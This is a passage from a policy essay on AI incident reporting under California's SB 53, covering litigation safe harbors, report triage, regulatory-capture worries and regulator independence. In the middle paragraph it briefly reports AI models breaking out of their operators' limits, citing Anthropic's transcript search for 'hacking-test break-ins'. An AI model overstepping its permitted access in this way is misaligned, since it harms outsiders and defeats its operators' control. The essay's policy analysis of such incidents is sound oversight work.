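Companies object that reports will become evidence against them in court. This concern is serious because McGregor describes companies that avoid writing down harm for fear of lawsuits. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not expressly stop a victim's lawyers from demanding the company's copy. A safe harbor could make the report itself inadmissible while leaving logs and other ordinary records available, as Congress did in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Victims could still prove their case, and the company would not be worse off for having reported promptly. A safe harbor that also covered the underlying facts would go too far, because any company facing a lawsuit could file a report to shield itself.

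Broader definitions might also send officials too many trivial reports. American drug regulators receive more than a million reports of side effects a year, many of them incomplete, and the Office of Emergency Services could not handle nearly that many reports of AI errors. A rule limited to models that break out of their operators' limits and affect outsiders would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like its hacking-test break-ins and found four serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes sorting reports by urgency as one of the design choices California must now make. Even simply separating incidents that need a response today from those useful mainly for statistics would help.

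Others suspect that large developers support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". OpenAI invited similar suspicion in August when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just had an embarrassing incident would benefit from a stricter rule, because its competitors would have to reveal their incidents too. Its support would be self-interested, but the rule would also let investors and the public compare companies more fairly.

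The objection applies more strongly to licenses and compulsory testing, which are expensive, than to incident reports. A report in California must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. A start-up could write that in an afternoon, and very few start-ups train models large enough for the law to apply.

Regulators could also become too friendly with the companies they oversee, especially because the field has so few experts. Among the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, although these moves are not evidence of favoritism. New York avoids one source of dependence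 by charging all large developers a share of its office's costs. No company chooses who checks it or can cut off the money after an unwelcome finding, as with the central fund for auditors in Gujarat.
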